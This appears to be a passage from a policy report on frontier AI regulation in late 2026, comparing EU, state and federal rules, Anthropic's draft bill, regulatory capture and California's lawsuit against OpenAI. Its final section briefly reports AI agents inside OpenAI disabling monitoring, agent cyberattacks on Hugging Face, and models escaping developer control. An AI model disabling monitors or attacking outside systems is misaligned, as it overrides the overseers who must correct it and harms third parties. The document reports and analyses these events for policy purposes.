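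The requirement for outside evaluation remained, with two exceptions. A company can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. There are so few evaluators that companies may often be unable to find one, although the second exception sounds like a loophole.

Campaign groups objected to the code's treatment of discrimination and to companies' access, since the chairs held separate workshops with model developers. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

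| | Compulsory | Optional | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework; reports on models, internal risks and incidents | Hiring outside evaluators; how strict the framework is | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
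| EU AI Act and code | Under the Act: assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | Signing the code, which adds outside evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 violations to fine it as much. The EU also covers more models, because it presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that such differences in definition and scope look small but have often blocked legislation.

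The public sees more under the American laws. European signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but need only publish summaries in some cases. AI Office officials may therefore learn things that researchers in California cannot, though those researchers can quote the documents that companies publish.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a federal bill. Its rules for frontier developers appear to draw on the three state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

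The July version of FRONTIER would have let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the penalty at up to $10 million a day for each violation. The bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

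Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it in November and then a discussion draft. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Trump had told AI firms to police themselves less than two months earlier.

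| | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | Commerce Department | Stronger ones survive | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Government, by refusing approval before release | Stronger ones survive | Introduced |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger ones survive | Discussion draft |
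| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overrides the main frontier AI laws | Private draft; Anthropic has promised changes |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. Under it, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against outsiders. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grew and require a certain level of human oversight, which in effect would let them ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would start 18 months after the bill passed, and only the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost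 immediately.

SAFE AI's government evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill, but officials could silence them, as they did the American testing centre. Private organisations can publish more freely if their licence allows it, but they need to earn income.

None of the bills is law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their prospects may then improve, because Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

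### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic had been showing legislators a bill of its own when Politico published it on 16 October. The draft would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

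Those two numbers also appear in SB 53, where they help define what a company has to write about. In Anthropic's draft, they determine when the government may intervene. A threshold that is reasonable for a report can be far too high for an emergency stop, because officials would have to show they expected a disaster on that scale before acting.

Hashim (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The judge would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy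 group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and the draft would override the state laws that might have filled that gap.

Overall, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER in important ways, and credited Anthropic with proposing a bill at all. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he liked the draft's provisions for keeping auditors on continuously and giving them information. He also saw a respectable reason to limit emergency powers, since a president could use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this after the government suspended Fable 5 in June. Mowshowitz thought the company had let that fear outweigh its concern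 about unsafe competitors.

Fear of a vindictive president explains the court's role better than it explains letting evaluators certify themselves, which does nothing to restrain a president. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that private evaluators should work under government authorisation and inspection, much as aviation regulators oversee aircraft testing. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, which a judge could provide. Self-certification, proposed four months later, drops the government oversight he had recommended. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

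On 30 November, Amodei published a more ambitious outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of advanced models before they train them or use them internally.
2. Independent testers examine the models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Evaluators work inside companies with employee-like access.
4. Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
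5. Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The waiting period would give evaluators time to study a model before it is used to help build the next one. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic keeps to the delay, legislators will have an example of the burden such a rule imposes, although a company that chooses when to delay can pick a convenient time.

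Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts thought Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright. Anthropic had not published a new draft bill based on Amodei's outline.

### Who influences the rules

Critics often speak of regulatory capture when a company helps to write its own rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a good law that a company asked for is not capture. Anthropic's draft can't be capture yet, because nobody has enacted it.

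The economist George Stigler's older theory of capture was mostly about established companies that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues also count it as capture when industry weakens or prevents rules. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society, who worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. They used these interviews and earlier research to describe 15 ways industry can influence policy, four of which the experts named most often.

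| Channel | How it works | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer debate towards some problems and supply the standards for measuring them | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies direct research or promote certain researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies choose what to reveal to a government that knows less than they do | 9 |

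These counts show which concerns were common among the people interviewed, but not how strong each channel is, since an expert who mentioned agenda-setting in passing counts the same as one who had seen it stop a bill. None of the 17 came from industry, and people who study or oppose corporate influence may see more of it than there is. The interviews also can't prove capture in any particular case. That would require evidence of what the law would have been without the companies' influence, and agreement that such a law would have been better for the public.

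New York comes close to providing the first part, because both versions of the RAISE Act are public and the ban on unreasonably risky releases was dropped after companies lobbied. It is harder to tell whether the public lost by this change. The ban could have stopped a dangerous launch, but nobody had settled what counted as an "unreasonable" risk, and a court might have struggled to apply it.

The evidence on academics is weaker still. Ten experts thought companies could influence policy through academics, but the research on grants and publications found little proof that company money changes what a professor studies. People move between these roles, and the Carnegie report on SB 53 lists several examples. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, is at OpenAI. Another author, Michael Chen, joined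 the California office that receives the companies' incident reports. These moves came after their work on the report and are no evidence of bias in it. But an expert who advises a state may already suspect that she will next work for a company the state regulates.

### A head start or a delay

Supporters of voluntary work argue that it gives legislators methods that have already been tried. In 2023 almost nobody could have written a sensible clause on what an evaluator inside a company may see or publish. By the end of 2026, a legislator could compare METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI and read the complaints about both. Amodei makes a related argument in his June essay, writing that Anthropic favoured transparency laws at first because strict rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the real dangers.

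Critics reply that years of pledges let governments put off binding rules. SB 1047 would have required audits in California from 2026, whereas the Illinois audits begin in 2028. But voluntary practices did not obviously cause this delay. Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover, and several companies lobbied hard against it. They would probably have lobbied just as hard without safety policies to point to, and the bill's drafters would have had less to build on.

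The evidence is better that voluntary practice can entrench a weak standard in law. SB 53 copied the form of the companies' policies and preserved the companies' freedom to rewrite them. New York then copied California, and Anthropic's draft would have applied a similar model nationally while stopping states from going further. Each legislature could cite the previous law as the reasonable position. The Illinois audits show that states can also add to what they copy, which is why the dispute over overriding state laws matters so much. A weak federal law does limited harm if states can go beyond it, but one that replaces stronger state laws could keep the standards of 2025 in force until Congress agrees on new ones.

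Legislators can also copy a practice and leave out the part that made it work. METR's most useful reviews depended on its reviewers being able to ask follow-up questions and tell readers what the company had removed. A law that only requires an "independent audit" every year could produce a large industry of auditors who do neither.

### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, the day the company signed its agreements with four evaluators. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first brought by any state over the cyberattacks by AI agents. Bonta relied on laws much older than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and that the company misled people about its precautions, which would violate the state's unfair competition law. If he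 wins on the second claim, companies could lose money in court over their voluntary statements about safety, even where no AI law requires those statements.

Bonta has asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Evaluators cannot seek these remedies. METR could tell OpenAI that its test environment was unsafe, but a judge could order the company to fix it and hold it in contempt of court if it ignored the order.

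A state can also demand evidence, although Bonta has so far obtained less than the evaluators did. OpenAI opened its records of the attack to METR and Redwood because it wanted their help. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, but his office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI sent "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages.

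The lawsuit gives the state ways to overcome this resistance. A judge can order OpenAI to produce records, and Bonta's lawyers can question an engineer under oath even if she isn't on a list of approved contacts. OpenAI can contest each request, but it can't end the case by withdrawing an invitation. However, the company will probably have released several more models before a trial.

No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. It has a point about the reports, since Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, as well as its research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A company lawyer who reads the complaint may well advise publishing less. Duties to report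 incidents, like those in SB 53, reduce this problem because staying silent is then illegal. But they work only if they cover the incident, and they may not cover an agent that switches off a monitor without hurting anyone.
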